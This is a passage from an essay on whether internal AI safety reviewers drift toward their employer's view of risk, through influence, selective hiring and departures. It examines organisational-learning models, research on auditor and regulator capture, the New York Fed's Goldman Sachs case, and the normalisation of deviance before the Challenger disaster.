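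Other studies give the cycle less support. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who had offers from two organisations and found that those who chose differently were substantially similar, differing only in their need for achievement. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reanalysed older data on managers and technical staff and found no link between personality fit and who left. The cycle is probably real, but its strength seems to vary with the trait and the organisation. Believing that one's employer may be endangering the public is a more direct reason to resign than having an unusual personality, so the effect on AI safety teams could be larger than these studies suggest, though no study of personality can establish that.

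### Organisations that learn from their members

Influence and turnover also interact. The best-known model of this is a computer simulation in March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). It represents reality as 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. For each fact, each of 50 employees has a right belief, a wrong belief or no belief. The organisation also has beliefs, which March calls its code. At an AI company, the code might be the safety framework, the standard tests and the arguments that staff can use in a risk report without defending them.

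In each period, an employee who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's position with a fixed probability, called the rate of socialisation. Meanwhile, the code moves towards the majority view among employees whose beliefs are more accurate than those in the code. Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the best-informed employees' beliefs, including their mistakes, enter the code and everyone else learns from it.

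Eventually all the employees hold the same beliefs as the code, and those beliefs stop changing, whether or not they are right. The organisation ends up knowing more when employees adopt the code's beliefs slowly, especially if the code changes quickly in response to theirs. The code can improve only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and slow learners keep disagreeing long enough for their correct beliefs to become part of it.

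March also found that a mix of fast and slow learners does better than a staff who all learn at the mix's average speed. The slow learners contribute most of the improvement but the fast ones get most of the benefit, so individuals have little reason to learn slowly. A reviewer who holds out against the company's view may likewise help the company while gaining little herself.

Turnover can have some of the same effect. When March let employees leave at random and replaced them with people whose beliefs were random, moderate turnover improved the code's knowledge, provided that socialisation was fast. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were right and wrong about different things. When socialisation was slow, turnover only reduced the code's knowledge, because people left before they had learned much. March then gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping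 in every period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of guesswork. When each employee had a 10% chance of being replaced in each period, it stayed at a moderate level.

Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, rebuilt March's model and ran it for 200 periods, whereas March had measured most of his turnover results after 20. Over 200 periods, some turnover was always better than none, though the best rate in a stable world was only about 1% of staff per period. At the best rate, turnover raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one. With enough turnover, fast socialisation was no longer harmful, because newcomers restored the variety it destroyed. A period has no fixed length, so these figures can't be converted into an annual rate for a safety team, and the model did not test whether planned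 turnover helps real reviewers.

The assumption that matters most for AI companies is about who leaves and who joins. In both simulations, the people who leave are a random sample and the code has not influenced the recruits' beliefs. March warns that turnover would be much less useful if recruits already resembled the code. The team of ten breaks both conditions, since its most unusual members left and its new ones agreed with the majority, so turnover reduced its variety. The models also assume, optimistically, that the organisation can identify which employees know more than it does. A company whose feared disasters have not yet happened can't use outcomes to judge who is right, so it may copy the people who are most confident or most senior. When Rodan promoted people to the policy-making group by length of service alone, his simulated organisation could not learn at all.

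### Leaving instead of objecting

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two things members can do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The threat of leaving can give a complaint more force. But when leaving is easy, people may go without much protest, and those who care most about the decline, and would have argued hardest against it, are often among the first to go.

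Suppose that a member of the team of ten will formally object to a release only if she puts the chance of serious failure above 25%. Three members put it that high before the departures and none do now, so nobody would object, even though the average estimate fell by only about half. When a decision depends on somebody speaking up, losing the few most worried members can matter more than the fall in the average.

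Hirschman's argument also implies that people who can make themselves heard have less reason to leave. *More Money, More Problems* reports what it describes as the first randomised test of his ideas in employment, held in Indian garment factories around the time of a wage rise that disappointed many workers. Giving workers a way to express their views made them 21% less likely to quit in the following months, and the effect was strongest among the most disappointed. The trial did not test the claim that easy exit weakens protest, and a garment worker's disappointment over pay is very different from a researcher's fears about a model. Still, it suggests that a channel for objections could keep worried reviewers in their jobs, where their colleagues would continue to influence them and their estimates might fall.

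### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

A company could also take a risk that every one of its employees would refuse if they had all the facts. A forum post, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, begins with a deliberately crude example. A company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no benefit, and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. If it followed only its financial interests, it would take the gamble, because the end of the world is financially no worse than bankruptcy. Decent employees would not want that, but the post lists ways the company might do it anyway.

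Dividing the work among teams is one way this can happen. Recognising the danger might require three facts, each known to a different team, and the teams may seldom talk. Suppose one group knows a model has become much better at laboratory biology, another knows that its safeguards weaken in very long conversations, and a third knows that some customers will use it without monitoring. Each could honestly report that its own finding was tolerable. The release would go ahead because no reviewer had all three facts, even though none had changed their views, kept quiet or been overruled.

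Hiring can have a similar result even when applicants are right on average. In the post's example, the true risk is 10% and people's guesses are scattered. If the company hires only those who think the risk is low enough to accept, its staff will all sincerely believe that the risk is acceptable, and they will be wrong. If the ten estimates used earlier came from ten applicants and the true figure were 20%, the applicants' average would be exactly right, but the five lowest guesses would average 8%. Dissent is also a coordination problem, according to the post. An employee who expects to lose her job for objecting and be replaced by someone more compliant may decide that objecting alone achieves nothing.

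According to the post, none of this needs a plan. It presents the mechanisms as possible and doesn't try to show how much each one matters. An OpenAI employee who replied thought selective hiring was "very real", since many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join, and those who care a lot often become stressed and leave. He doubted that compartmentalised information explained much, at least so far, because knowing more would not change most people's level of worry. He said that teams in a large company fail to talk to each other by default, and often don't change course even when they do. He also thought that people hardly ever lost their jobs merely for caring about extinction.

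These are one person's guesses about one company, but he had no obvious reason to concede selective hiring while playing down the division of information. He also described a pressure the post barely mentions. Safety work gets much more support if it improves the models or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. Researchers can therefore keep all their original fears but spend their time on other work, which leaves the company with less evidence about the dangers that worry those researchers most.

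In another reply, a commenter objected that employees may know about the risk and accept it because they think a less responsible company would take over if theirs failed. That reasoning could be correct, as the commenter allowed. Worryingly, people at many AI companies believe this about their own employer, and they can't all be right. Influence, selection and motivated reasoning would each tend to produce this belief, so its popularity is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

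### Data that would separate influence from selection

If a team stays the same size, simple accounting divides any change in its average into two parts:

$$\text{change in average} = s \times (\text{average change among stayers}) + (1-s) \times (\text{average of arrivals} - \text{average of leavers})$$

Here $s$ is the share of the original team that stayed. In the team of ten, $s$ is 0.7, the stayers kept the same estimates, the arrivals averaged 5% and the leavers averaged 40%. The formula gives $0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (5 - 40) = -10.5$ points, which is the whole fall in the team's average. If the seven stayers had also lowered their estimates by two points each, the average would have dropped to 8.1%, and changed minds would have accounted for 1.4 points of the fall. A yearly survey that reports only the team's average doesn't provide enough data for this calculation.

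A company that first asks recruits for their estimates a month into the job may already have missed some influence, given how quickly people in the experiments took on a side. Surveying only those who remain after three years will also tend to overstate how much working there changes a typical recruit, because reviewers who have come to share the company's view have less reason to leave than those who haven't. It would be better to follow everyone who joined in a given year, including those who later quit.

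Research on friendship shows why the early measurement matters. Friends tend to be alike, which could be because they influence each other or because people choose friends who are already similar to them. Angela Bahns and colleagues examined both explanations, and a psychologist quoted in Medical Xpress' *New study finds our desire for 'like-minded others' is hard-wired* (2016) concluded that similarity before the friendship explained more than later influence did. But people choose their friends more freely than their colleagues, so influence could play a larger part at work.

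Records of who works with whom would help to identify influence. If Friedkin and Johnsen's rule is roughly right, a reviewer surrounded by worried teammates should move less than a similar reviewer placed among product engineers, and her estimate should start to move if she is transferred to join them. The most useful transfers would be those made regardless of anyone's views, such as when a whole office closes. The speed of the change would also help to tell the explanations apart. Under the rule, the lone reviewer moves ten of her nearly seventeen points in the first round and then levels off, whereas under moral seduction she would keep moving in small steps with each release. If the problem is that each team holds different information, estimates should jump when the teams pool what they know.

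A commenter on the forum post suggested some questions that a company could answer from its own files. One was how many of the employees who had voiced a serious disagreement were still on the same team, or still at the company, two years later. If a smaller proportion of them had stayed than of colleagues who had not objected, that would point to attrition. If a high proportion had stayed, they might still have been influenced to change their minds, and somebody would have to ask them whether they still disagreed.

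## Do auditors and regulators come to share the views of those they check?

Auditors and bank supervisors have long been in a position similar to that of internal reviewers at AI companies today. They constantly meet the staff of the organisations they check, they apply rules that leave a lot to judgement, and their mistakes mostly harm other people. But they are formally more independent than internal reviewers, since an auditor works for a separate firm and a supervisor works for the state. If even they come to share the views of the organisations they check, employees would seem to be at greater risk of doing so. Researchers have found some signs that auditors and supervisors do come to share these views, mostly in surveys taken at a single moment, but a few results suggest the opposite.

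### The argument that impartial audits are impossible

Investors rely on an auditor to tell them whether they can trust a company's accounts. But the company's management hires and pays the auditor, and can end the contract. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) that this arrangement makes objectivity "psychologically impossible", even for the most honest auditors.

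Bazerman and colleagues thought that bias enters while an auditor is working out what the figures mean, so that she honestly reports a judgement that already favours the client. In their view, the profession had written its rules for a different problem, in which an auditor forms an unbiased opinion and is then tempted to misreport it. Threats and appeals to conscience might keep her honest in that case. But the American accountants' code of ethics told members not to "knowingly misrepresent facts", which can't help with an auditor who misrepresents them without realising it.

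Their evidence came mainly from the motorcycle-case experiments, but they gave reasons to expect a larger bias in auditing. An auditor knows the managers whom a bad opinion would hurt, but can't identify the investors who might lose money. By the 1990s accounting firms were also competing harder for clients, sometimes auditing at a loss for a year or two to win them, and were earning more from selling consultancy to the companies they audited. A firm that gave an unfavourable opinion could lose both the audit and the consultancy contracts.

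One of their examples was Phar-Mor, an American chain of discount drugstores that filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992. Its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, had failed to notice that the company had overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years. Investors who sued said that the partner in charge had missed out on extra profit-sharing in 1988 because he sold too few of the firm's services, and had then started selling them to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president. A jury found the firm liable. The case shows how an auditor can develop a financial motive and personal ties at a client, but not whether the partner sincerely believed the accounts.

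"Impossible" is too strong a word for the evidence. The experiments are consistent with many people having no bias, and Moore and colleagues later found only a modest bias when they tested professional auditors.

### An experiment with groups of auditors

King (2000), in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, objected that auditors also have ties to each other through their teams, firms and profession, and that these might counteract their ties to clients. He tested the idea on 44 pairs of business students, with one student acting as a manager and the other as an auditor. The instructions called them player A and player B rather than manager and auditor.

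In each round the manager held an investor's money and secretly chose to steal about 48%, 70% or 88% of it. The auditor predicted his choice, and her prediction determined how thorough and expensive the audit was. If she correctly predicted the least theft, she earned 22 units on average and he earned 47. But he could then raise his earnings to 66 by stealing the most, which left her with a loss of about 4. Game theory predicts that he will steal the middle amount and she will predict it, because neither can then gain by changing alone, although she earns only 10 and he earns only 36. The auditors learned how much the managers had stolen only after 18 or 19 rounds.

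King varied whether managers had a chance to win the auditors' trust and whether the auditors formed a group. In half of the sessions, each pair first played five "get acquainted" rounds for a flat payment, after which the auditor saw what the manager had chosen. Before every round, the manager could also send a non-binding promise to steal the least. The auditors who formed a group introduced themselves, wore name tags, chose a team name and worked on a quiz together. King also told them that he would post the name of whichever auditor ended up with the highest damages.

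| What King added | Auditors expected the least theft | Managers stole the most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% of rounds | 46% of rounds |
| Promises | 68% | 62% |
| Promises and an auditors' group | 48% | 51% |
| An auditors' group | 31% | 34% |

When managers could make promises but there was no group, they promised to steal the least in 192 of 203 rounds and kept that promise in only 49. The auditors trusted them anyway, and the managers exploited that trust. Group membership returned trust to near its starting level. King concluded that one psychological force can cancel another, so the claim that auditors cannot be independent goes too far.

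His result is encouraging for companies that keep their safety staff together as a team, but the experiment is a weak reply to the 1997 argument. That argument depends on the client hiring and paying the auditor, and King's managers did neither. The auditors received a flat fee and lost money when they trusted a manager who stole, so the game tested whether they were gullible more than whether they took on the views of someone they depended on. Every group also had both team spirit and the threat of public embarrassment, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the result. The sample was small, with only 11 pairs in each setting.

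The groups could also become too suspicious. When auditors in groups had received no promises, they expected the worst theft in 49% of rounds, but the managers committed it in only 34%. A close team of critics might similarly protect an AI reviewer from her employer's optimism but leave her more worried than the evidence justifies.

### Auditors who identify with their clients

Identification is how far a person sees membership of a group as part of who they are, and an auditor can identify with a client without ever having worked for it. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) reports a survey of 252 practising auditors about their attachment to a client and a disagreement with it. Those who identified more with the client were more likely to accept its preferred position, while those who identified strongly with their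 profession were less likely to.

Swedish surveys have found much the same. In *Auditors' identification with their clients*, Svanberg and Öhman (2015) reported that, among 141 auditors outside the four largest firms, those who identified more with their clients were more likely to give way to them. In *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics*, 152 experienced audit partners imagined a negotiation with their largest client, and those who identified more with clients were more likely to choose to concede or compromise.

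A survey taken once can't show whether auditors give way because they identify with a client, or come to identify with it after giving way several times because doing so makes the concessions easier to live with. The surveys also provide little support for the idea that auditors become more likely to give way simply as time passes. Bamber and Iyer found that more experienced auditors were less likely to give way. This doesn't rule out belief drift, because long experience may be spread across many clients, and those who gave way most readily may have left the profession or gone to work for a client.

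Closeness to a client may not always be harmful. Herda and Lavelle, in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, found that identifying with a client and being committed to it had opposite effects on objectivity. This is perhaps because an auditor who feels responsible for a company's welfare has a reason to give it bad news, while one who thinks of the company as part of herself may take the bad news personally. A safety researcher can likewise want her employer to succeed without adopting its view of the risks.

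Open pressure from a client seems to make auditors more cautious. The Smith School of Business describes research in which German auditors who perceived more pressure from a client were less willing to accept its aggressive accounting. Data from an earlier experiment with American auditors showed a similar pattern. Auditors may find admiration harder to resist. Neidermeyer (2017) describes a study of 198 Swedish auditors in which those whose clients had inspiring, "transformational" leaders were less objective. Identification with the client explained only part of the effect. If this holds for AI companies, a chief executive the safety staff admire could influence their judgement more than one who bullies them.

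Company records provide a little evidence on whether auditors' views change over time. *External auditor characteristics and internal control reporting under SOX section 302* compared American companies that had weaknesses in their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep their accounts accurate. Companies that had kept the same auditor for longer were less likely to disclose the weaknesses. Their auditors may have come to share their views, but the same pattern could appear if companies tend to replace auditors who find problems and keep those who were lenient from the start. According to Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*, only about 5% of companies change auditors in a year, and they often do so after a control weakness has come to light or they have had to reissue old accounts.

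### Stricter insiders

Employees who identify more strongly with their company may check it more strictly. Companies employ internal auditors to check their procedures, and these auditors are probably accounting's closest equivalent to an AI company's internal reviewers. *The effects of employer and client identification* (Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell, 2012) compared how internal and external auditors evaluated weaknesses in a company's controls. The internal auditors identified with the company more strongly than the external auditors did. Stronger identification went with more lenient evaluations among the external auditors, as in the surveys, but with stricter evaluations among the internal auditors.

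One plausible explanation is that loyal auditors in the two groups help the company in different ways. An external auditor's unfavourable opinion can embarrass the client in front of investors, so leniency looks like a favour. An internal auditor can report a weakness while the company still has time to fix it, and she will have to live with the consequences if it doesn't. The more she cares about the company, the more reason she has to be strict. The same may be true of a red teamer who finds a hole in a model's safeguards a month before launch.

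This strictness may not extend to the people in charge. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) reports an experiment in which internal auditors were less likely to class a problem as a material weakness, the most serious category, when it concerned the "tone at the top" (the example that senior managers set) than when it concerned a particular process. A bad example is harder to document than a missing signature, so the auditors may have been less sure how serious the problem was. But if they were deferring to senior managers, an AI company's reviewers might also be much less strict about senior managers' decisions, such as releasing models too quickly, than about a faulty filter.

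### Cultural capture before the financial crisis

Banks do not pay fees to financial regulators as they do to auditors, though some agencies depend on banks for funds. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) asks why American regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the crisis that began in 2007. In one of its examples, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that Citibank had to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had based its card business because they were favourable. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

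Other agencies were accommodating too. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, declined to enforce consumer protection laws against some mortgage lenders owned by banking groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission let the big investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, which allowed them to borrow more. In return it gained new powers to oversee them, which it hardly used.

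Kwak's explanation is cultural capture, which he thinks works through three channels. The first is identity, because people tend to trust people they see as members of their own group. In one experiment he cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned platoons at random. Until 2010 no federal agency had protecting bank customers as its main task, so people rarely became bank regulators to defend borrowers. They were more likely to see themselves as guardians of an efficient financial system, or to identify with the bankers. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by officials setting up the new consumer bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," and then named the bank regulator they worked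 for.

Status is the second channel, because people are more inclined to copy and agree with those they look up to. Before the crisis, bankers earned vast sums, and leading economists supported their ideas about efficient markets. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a theory that famous professors endorsed. Kwak accepts that a professor's endorsement can be good evidence. But agreeing with the most advanced theory also made a regulator feel sophisticated, whether or not the theory was right.

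His third channel is relationships. People care what others think of them, especially others who can see what they do and whom they will meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of colleagues who sat behind her and could watch her work, but only if they often shared shifts. Regulators see bankers far more often than they see bank customers. In early 2011 the head of the derivatives regulator said that probably over 90% of the agency's 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with large institutions and corporations.

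Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where an industry is prestigious and has a social purpose its regulators can share, where the two sides are alike and know each other socially, and where the issues are technically hard. All of this applies to AI companies and their internal reviewers. However, the experiments he cites mostly measure trust, generosity and effort. They make it plausible that these influences could change what a regulator believes about a risk, but they don't test whether that happens.

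A later case provides more direct evidence of what officials were thinking. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) discusses emails from the Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of Abacus, a mortgage investment sold by Goldman Sachs. James Kidney, a veteran lawyer at the agency, wanted to pursue Goldman's senior executives. The head of the team argued for restraint, describing defendants in such cases as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kidney had warned his colleagues against adopting the thinking of the people who created these investments. The emails show that sympathy at least partly influenced a decision, though Kwak allows that the agency might not have won the larger case. They don't show whether the team leader had ever thought differently.

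### A survey of Dutch supervisors

In *I just cannot get you out of my head* (2014), Veltrop and de Haan, two economists at the Dutch central bank, tried to measure identification with an industry directly. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to supervisors at the central bank and at the Netherlands' other financial supervisor, and analysed 254 replies. On average, the supervisors had worked in the financial sector for about five years before joining and had since spent about six years as supervisors.

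Six questions measured how far the supervisors identified with the financial sector. They rated, for example, how far criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult, and whether they said "we" or "they" when talking about it. The average was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Four more questions measured how far they identified with their own profession, and the average was 4.5. The supervisors also rated their own task performance as they thought their boss would, on statements such as whether they adequately completed their duties.

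Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more. With other factors held constant, those who identified with it more rated their performance lower, but the relationship depended on how strongly they also identified as supervisors. If $P$ is a supervisor's professional identification, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, the results come to roughly

$$\text{effect of identifying with the sector} = -0.20 + 0.17\,P$$

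One standard deviation more identification with the sector goes with rated performance about 0.37 standard deviations lower for a supervisor with a weak professional identity ($P = -1$), but only 0.03 lower for one with a strong professional identity ($P = 1$). Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend strengthening supervisors' professional identity, for example through training courses and professional associations, instead of trying to keep them away from bankers.

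This fits what Bamber and Iyer found among auditors and, more loosely, King's result. But performance is a poor guide to belief drift, because someone can complete her duties adequately and still be too easy on the banks. The survey did not ask about any decision concerning a bank. Self-ratings are also a doubtful measure of performance, and these averaged 6.1 out of 7. The negative relationship between identifying with the sector and performance appears clearly only after statistical adjustment. The unadjusted correlation was −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero.

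The most relevant result for belief drift is how identification with the industry varied with time as a supervisor. Veltrop and de Haan write that time in the job made no difference, and cite this as a reason to doubt that rotating supervisors would help. But their own regression shows a small, statistically significant increase of 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time in the job, or about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale for an extra five or six years. This could be drift, or supervisors who identified less with the industry may have tended to leave sooner. Years previously spent in the industry had a slightly larger effect, so supervisors' earlier careers seem to have mattered at least as much as their time in the job.

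A strong professional identity may also protect people only while they have it in mind. Bauer's *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* makes this argument about auditors, based on the theory that people act on whichever identity is most prominent at the time. Internal reviewers at AI companies may have less of a professional identity to draw on. Auditors have a professional body and a code of ethics written for their job, while many safety researchers have only a loose community, much of which works for the same few companies.

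### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks and assigns teams of examiners to each. It has also long exchanged senior staff with Wall Street. Veltrop and de Haan note that two of its former presidents became investment-bank executives, and that William Dudley, its president when they wrote, had come from Goldman Sachs.

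In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had failed to act on the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and had access to internal material. His confidential report said that staff were afraid to speak up, weakened their criticism to reach consensus, and deferred too much to the banks they supervised. One employee told him they saw regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring independent thinkers and encouraging them to disagree.

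Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in banking compliance, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as one of its new specialist examiners and worked on its Goldman Sachs team. She came to distrust how her colleagues handled the bank and secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014.

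In one recording, the senior official on the team describes a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as legal but shady. The examiners raise it with Goldman only cautiously, and afterwards some worry that they pushed too hard. Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors pressed her to soften that finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her soon afterwards. It said the reason was poor performance and rejected her allegations. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whose account was right.

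This case is weak evidence of belief drift, though people often cite it as proof of capture. The official who privately called a deal shady seems to have kept his own judgement but hesitated to act on it, which is closer to self-censorship. The fear that Beim found also suggests that people still had objections but did not voice them. If Segarra's account is right, her dismissal is an example of selection, since the examiner who disagreed most openly was the one who left. The best hint of drift is the new employee's remark about three weeks, but it could also describe people quickly learning what not to say.

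Protecting dissent could help an examiner who thinks a deal is shady but is afraid to say so. It would not help an examiner who has come to think the deal is fine, so that problem needs a different remedy.

### What it would take to prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the volume containing Kwak's chapter, wanted to make accusations of capture harder to sustain. Baxter quotes their complaint that critics "leap from an event" to sweeping conclusions about an agency's culture, which is a fair warning to anyone who relies on the Segarra recordings. According to Kwak, they define capture as regulation moving repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, as a result of the industry's own intent and action.

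Kwak admits that the years before the crisis don't clearly meet this standard. A disastrous outcome doesn't prove that a decision was wrong when officials made it, and most of the policies had a respectable rationale. For instance, freeing banks from fifty different sets of rules on late fees might have made credit cheaper for everyone. He finds other actions much harder to defend, such as letting the mortgage lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection so that it looked healthier than it was.

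An examiner could absorb a bank's outlook merely by working there every day, without the bank intending it. That would not be capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, which requires intent. Belief drift should be easier to establish than capture in one respect, because researchers would need to find out whether the examiner's beliefs changed and why, but would not have to settle what the public interest required.

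Kwak's largest concession is that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because there are always several explanations for why a person believes something. Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations, but he doubts that anyone could do the same with real regulatory policy. He still thinks it would be a mistake to ignore the possibility of cultural capture, because the rules would then guard only against bribery. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it is not evidence that cultural capture happened.

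The most serious alternative explanation is that supervisors and bankers shared an economic outlook that neither had got from the other. Many economists and politicians then believed that free financial markets would allocate money well. Selection may also have played a part, since presidents who favoured deregulation, from Ronald Reagan onwards, could appoint officials who had wanted looser rules long before taking office. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Donald Kohn, then a Fed governor, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, both criticised him strongly. If the view was this widespread, a supervisor could have picked it up at university or from the newspapers and kept it throughout her career.

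Some of the leniency may also have been part of the job. Baxter points out that Congress created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 1863 largely to build up a system of national banks, and that promoting their growth is still part of its implicit mission. The office may therefore have supported Citibank to serve that mission, not because its officials had come to think like bankers. An AI company's safety staff can be in a similar position if their job includes helping the company release models as well as checking them.

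A shared outlook doesn't explain everything, however. Baxter describes repeated public disputes between American financial agencies, for example over how banks should report their reserves against bad loans and what should count towards their capital. Officials who had read the same economics and watched the same markets still disagreed, often according to what their agencies were meant to protect. Belonging to an agency may have changed how they saw the evidence, as Kwak's theory of identity implies. It is just as possible that they agreed about the evidence but had different legal duties, and we can't tell which from their public positions.

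## What happened to safety offices inside other high-risk organisations?

Safety engineers at NASA, certifiers at Boeing and risk managers at banks are paid by the organisations they check, so they are closer to an AI company's internal reviewers than auditors or supervisors are. After disasters, investigators have published detailed records of what some of them knew and said. Those records include one well-documented case in which the engineers and managers responsible for the space shuttle's boosters gradually and, it seems, sincerely changed their judgement of a danger. They did not work in NASA's safety offices, which mostly lacked the authority, staff or information to object.

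### NASA's silent safety offices

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber O-ring seals had failed in the cold. On a conference call with NASA the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against launching. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers, titled its chapter on the safety staff "The Silent Safety Program" and was surprised to realise, after many hours of testimony, that no witness had mentioned them.

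The commission found that NASA's safety staff had little power. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At the launch site, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared shuttles for flight. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency but had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982 and then let its safety workforce shrink while the number of flights grew, apparently because it thought routine flights needed less checking.

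The safety offices also missed evidence in their own files. Only one of the first nine flights damaged an O-ring in a field joint, the kind of joint that failed on Challenger, but more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth did. Nobody analysed the trend, although Marshall's head of quality assurance said afterwards that, when properly assembled, the data "just jumps off the page at you". Problem reports also kept listing the joint as having a dependable backup seal for more than three years after NASA officially decided it did not.

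This was mainly a failure of authority and capacity, since managers never consulted the safety staff. But one episode hints at belief drift. In 1983 the director of safety at the Johnson Space Center submitted a rule change that stopped the centres reporting most flight safety problems to shuttle programme managers. He later said the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was operational. The commission found it hard to understand why a safety director would propose this. He seems to have shared the agency's view that flying had become routine, but we have no record of his earlier views, so we can't tell whether they had changed.

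### How O-ring damage became acceptable

For her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years reconstructing the decisions about the boosters. She looks back on that research in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). She found a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept as normal something it would once have treated as a warning. In this case, the original design did not allow for any hot gas to touch the O-rings.

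The Rogers Commission documented the main steps. The first four rows below mostly concern field joints, and the last concerns a nozzle joint, which had similar seals but a more reliable backup.

| When | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main seal | They did not report it at the next top-level launch review |
| December 1982 | The backup seal might not work once the joint flexed | NASA moved the joint to its most serious risk category, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
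| February 1984 | Erosion in both a field joint and a nozzle joint | They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and noted that a test seal had held with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the main seals on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called this "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main seal had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint and then waived it for every later flight |

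According to Vaughan, engineers repeatedly treated new damage as a possible danger, investigated it, calculated a safety margin and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next shuttle came back safely, the decision became a precedent. The warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now. Some flights returned undamaged after an apparent fix, and the damage of January 1985 followed an exceptional cold spell that seemed unlikely to recur.

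The April 1985 damage was nearly twice the supposed maximum. The engineers explained this too, concluding that the seal had been faulty from the start and that the pressure test before launch had been too weak to reveal it, so they raised the pressure. Each decision had a technical justification, but the joints were getting worse. The Rogers Commission found that stronger tests blew holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the seals. Nozzle seals had shown problems on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200.

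The commission believed that managers had dismissed their engineers' warnings for years, which would make this a case of overruling. Vaughan studied more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and concluded instead that managers and engineers had accepted the damage together. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written the earlier assessments that found the risk acceptable. She also points out that 15 working engineers took part in the call before the launch, but the commission heard public testimony only from the seven who had opposed launching.

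Vaughan's account is convincing about the years before 1985, but it doesn't fit well with a memo that Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, sent to a vice-president six months before the accident. Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" and warned of a catastrophe that would cost lives. Vaughan replies that "catastrophe" was a routine category at NASA that applied to more than 700 shuttle parts, but this doesn't explain his fear. Boisjoly also called the policy of flying without fear of failure while looking for a fix "mistakenly accepted". He seems to have stopped sharing the group's view after seeing the April damage, though he asked for a team to solve the problem rather than an end to flights.

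Most of those involved had sincerely accepted the risk for years, but the final decision to launch came from overruling and self-censorship. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes how NASA managers on the call that night found errors in Thiokol's charts and challenged its engineers unusually harshly. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and came back recommending a launch. People at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected. Some participants had relevant information but kept quiet because they thought it was not their place to speak. All but one of Thiokol's engineers ended the call expecting more damage but no disaster, and the one who feared a disaster had said nothing on the line.

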